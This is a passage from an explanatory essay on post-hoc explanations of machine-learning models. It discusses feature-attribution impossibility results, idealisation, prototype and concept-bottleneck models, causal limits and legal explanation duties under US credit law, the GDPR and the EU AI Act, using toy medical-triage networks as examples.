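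A deep network has no such short path, since it uses most of its weights for every patient, but some short statements about it are still true. In the first toy network, "without the oxygen feature, this patient's score would fall below the threshold" is true, and anyone with access to the network can check it. The same statement may not hold for the next patient, and much of the danger Rudin describes comes from readers who take a statement about one case as a rule.

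### Simplifications and distortions

A module that leaves things out can also be defended by comparison with scientific models, which are often useful even though parts of them are false. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that explanations simplify, but argues that they can still provide understanding if people know where they are inaccurate.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks which departures from full faithfulness are acceptable. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this barely affects the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. By contrast, a Dutch pollution model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This made the calculation easier but put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan applies a view of idealisation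 in which a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

An explanation of the first toy network could leave out the portable scanner, because without it the patient's score is still 2.5 and the recommendation stands. An explanation of the second network has to include the scanner, because without it the score falls from 4.2 to −0.3. Even for the first network, the omission is safe only for some patients. If this patient's oxygen activation had been 1.5 instead of 2, the score would have been 2.05 with the scanner and 1.75 without it, so the recommendation would have depended on the scanner.

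Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails and which equation to use instead. Explanation modules rarely come with equivalent information. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations. The comparison with science therefore provides a standard for judging modules, but does not show that they meet it.

### Why feature scores can mislead about changes

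A borrower who learns that income counted in favour of the application may assume that a higher income would have helped more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most popular scores cannot support this kind of conclusion in general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- The method is *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of baseline inputs.
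- The method is *linear*. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Two models that use only income show the problem. Income is scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1, and each model's output changes linearly between the points in the table.

| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
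|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Completeness requires income's score to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But a small rise in income would raise model A's output and lower model B's. The score correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but the applicant wants to know what would happen if their income changed slightly.

The theorem extends this to any two behaviours near the input. For each one, some model behaves that way and still produces the same score. A test that relies only on the score therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing when it tries to tell whether raising a feature helps, or whether the model responds to the feature at all.

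The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its present value, with some of the baseline lying further away, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to bend as model B does. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply and the scores give the right answer.

A guarantee that covers every possible model is a demanding standard, and explanation methods might do better on trained networks than in the theorem's worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image results matter less in practice,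 because each feature was a single pixel and few people want to know the effect of one pixel.

Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions more directly, by changing the feature and looking at the output. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output ever moves by more than ε as one feature changes by up to δ, and knows that the output never changes faster than *L* per unit. Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* random trials can detect such a response with a probability of

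1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

and never give a false alarm. With ε = 0.05 and both δ and *L* equal to 1, thirty trials detect it 96% of the time. The number of trials grows very quickly when features have to change together. In their example with ten features, a similar test needs about 20,000 runs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a hospital trains its network twice on records in which the finger sensor and the blood test nearly always agree. One version might rely mostly on the sensor and the other mostly on the blood test, with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking would differ between the two versions, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The module could leave the two tests unranked, but then the ranking would be incomplete. Even so,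 "low oxygen, from either test" would probably be the better explanation for a doctor.

### When an explanation tells the user anything new

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, assume the user has in mind a set of models that the base model could be. The recommendation rules out every model that would have given a different one. The explanation is *informative* if it then rules out some still-possible pattern of outputs on other inputs.

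If a user knows that a model with one input is a straight line and outputs 5 when the input is 2, learning that the slope is 1.5 determines every other output. At an input of 4, for example, the output must be 8. But if the line may have ripples up to 0.01 high, the slope at one point could belong to a ripple, so knowing it no longer rules out any pattern of outputs at other points. The explanation is still true, but it doesn't help the user predict the model's other outputs.

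Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four common kinds of explanation. An *anchor* is a rule about the input under which most cases get the same output.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient is limited and can change only gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
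| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual case | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or no closer example gets a different output |

Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, if the rules do not overlap). A complex enough model can match each explanation in a tiny region and behave in any way elsewhere.

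These results apply to tabular data and assume that the module calculates its explanations exactly. They also cover only what a user can rule out with certainty. A doctor might reasonably think that a network whose output changes sharply between similar patients is unlikely, and treat an explanation as evidence on that basis. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning for later work. However, their standard is very low, since an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out very little.

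A module should therefore report the range of cases to which its explanation applies. "Low blood oxygen decided this case" is more useful if the module has also run the network on patients with slightly different readings and found that the same reason still holds. Users need a check like this even when the provider is honest, and a dishonest provider can change the explanations without changing the predictions.

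### Models built to explain themselves

Rudin instead proposes using a model simple enough to read. She compares COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules that the CORELS learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The two had similar error rates. A judge can see at once that the list ignores how serious the current charge is.

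Rudin also gives a general reason to expect simple models to do well. Limited data usually allows many different models with about the same accuracy, and a large, varied set of them probably includes one that people can understand. Finding that model can require difficult computation and knowledge of the field. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well interpretable models did.

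This is a strong case for tables with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or loan applications. Images are harder, because no short rule about pixels can recognise a bird. For these, Rudin describes *prototype networks*, in which the comparison with past cases is part of the calculation:

1. During training, the network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
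2. For a new image, it measures how similar parts of the image are to each prototype.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class.

In a prototype network, the prototypes and their weighted similarities to the input are the reasons for the classification, whereas a module that adds prototypes to a finished network has to establish that connection afterwards. Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on.

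The similarities can still mislead. The network measures them between activations, but the user sees only two image patches and has to guess what they have in common. Suppose a prototype network for chest X-rays matches a patch of the new image with a patch from an earlier pneumonia patient, with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2. The match adds 1.8 to the score. A doctor might assume the patches matched because both show a similar shadow on the lung, when the network responded to a similar brightness produced by the same portable scanner. The doctor would then know exactly how much the match contributed but be wrong about why. Two of the networks whose explanations misled people in the HIVE studies were of this general kind.

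Madsen and colleagues built the explanation into the training of a language model, Steerling-8B. Just before the model scores each possible next token, an extra module adds up the contributions of separate concepts, so the score divides exactly into parts, as in the last layer of the toy network. To get the concepts, they labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with a vocabulary of over 33,000 concepts.

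They also found that adding the concept module made models slightly worse, by a fixed amount that did not grow with size across a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of the output. This is good evidence that interpretability does not have to reduce performance more as models grow, although the largest current models are far beyond the range tested.

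The exact sum begins at the concepts, so a concept's contribution does not show how the earlier layers detected that concept. A user can see that "respiratory illness" raised the score of a word, but would need another method to learn which cue in the text activated the concept. Part of each score also comes from components that have no human label.

### A true account of the model can be false about the world

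A doctor or scientist may want to use an explanation to learn about disease rather than about the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfect predictor does not justify this use. Reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither requires the model to reach its answers in the way the world produces the outcomes.

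The second toy network could be quite reliable, because sicker patients tend to get portable scans. "The portable scanner determined the recommendation" would be a faithful explanation of it. But portable scanners do not make people ill, so removing them from a hospital would not make its patients healthier. Neither better predictions nor a more detailed explanation of the network would correct the mistake of treating the scanner as a cause of illness.

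Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can still be scientifically useful by suggesting hypotheses, which then need support from existing theory, systems whose workings are already known, or experiments. The heatmaps that prompted researchers to teach medical students about sun damage were useful in this way because the researchers went on to test the idea.

### When a justification is enough

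*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that people rely on human experts whose explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements. The paper argues that post-hoc explanations can also be valuable without reproducing the model's reasoning, if they help doctors predict the model's behaviour, make better decisions or justify those decisions. It cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when heatmaps accompanied the model's output.

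The comparison with human experts is convincing when the listener can check the reason. If a colleague recommends admission because of low oxygen, the doctor can look at the chart, and it hardly matters whether the colleague actually decided on instinct. It matters much more when the doctor is deciding whether to trust the colleague's judgement about future patients. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations may not reliably reveal a model's shortcuts. They suggest combining these explanations with information about how the developers built and tested the system, which a doctor could use to judge its general reliability.

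A justification is therefore enough for judging whether a recommendation is good, provided someone can check the reasons independently. An auditor looking for discrimination or a developer looking for a fault needs to know what the network used, so a justification is not enough for them.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, find that in social and legal practice a decision-maker owes an explanation when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone else, there is something to gain from knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. People then usually want to know only what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases had different results.

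These questions do not require an account of every step inside the network, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that regulators treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system. The explanation system gives a rule that people can understand, and a tester checks whether the rule still predicts the AI system's output after small changes to the input. If an explanation module attached to the second toy network identifies low oxygen as the deciding factor, its rule predicts that a patient with normal oxygen would not be admitted. But with an oxygen activation of zero, the network's score is still 4.0 and it recommends admission, so the explanation fails.

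A regulator could use this test to measure how often a module's explanations hold and to find the cases where they fail. The regulator would not need to see the network's weights, so the company might be able to protect its trade secrets. But the tester has to know which factors to change. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that nobody can look for a stand-in for age if the data never recorded age, and they recommend that developers store enough information about each decision to test it later.

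### What the law asks for

Whether a legally required explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model depends on the law. Rudin complained in 2018 that this requirement was unclear.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a convincing reason that played no part in the decision does not comply. The explanation must be faithful about which factors mattered, but it needs very little detail about the computation. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

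In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, issued a circular stating that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. It also warned that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of any post-hoc explanation methods they use. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the withdrawal did not repeal the Act or the regulation.

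In the European Union, the leading case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be clear enough to meet this requirement. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

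The court's suggestion is close to the counterfactual test of Doshi-Velez and colleagues. It also fits the reply to Rudin, since a statement about how one person's result would have changed can be short and true even if nobody could summarise the whole model. Deriving that statement from SHAP values would be risky, for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues give. Rerunning the model on the changed data would be safer.

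Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness and for emergency patient triage. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a doctor or bank employee makes the final decision, a case that the GDPR right to information about automated decisions may not cover. But because the article refers to the elements of the decision rather than the features inside the model, a hospital might comply by stating that the network recommended admission and that the doctor agreed because of the oxygen reading, without establishing why the network recommended it.

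*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so it is less clear when it will take effect in practice. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a customer like the one in the Dun & Bradstreet case would still rely on the GDPR.
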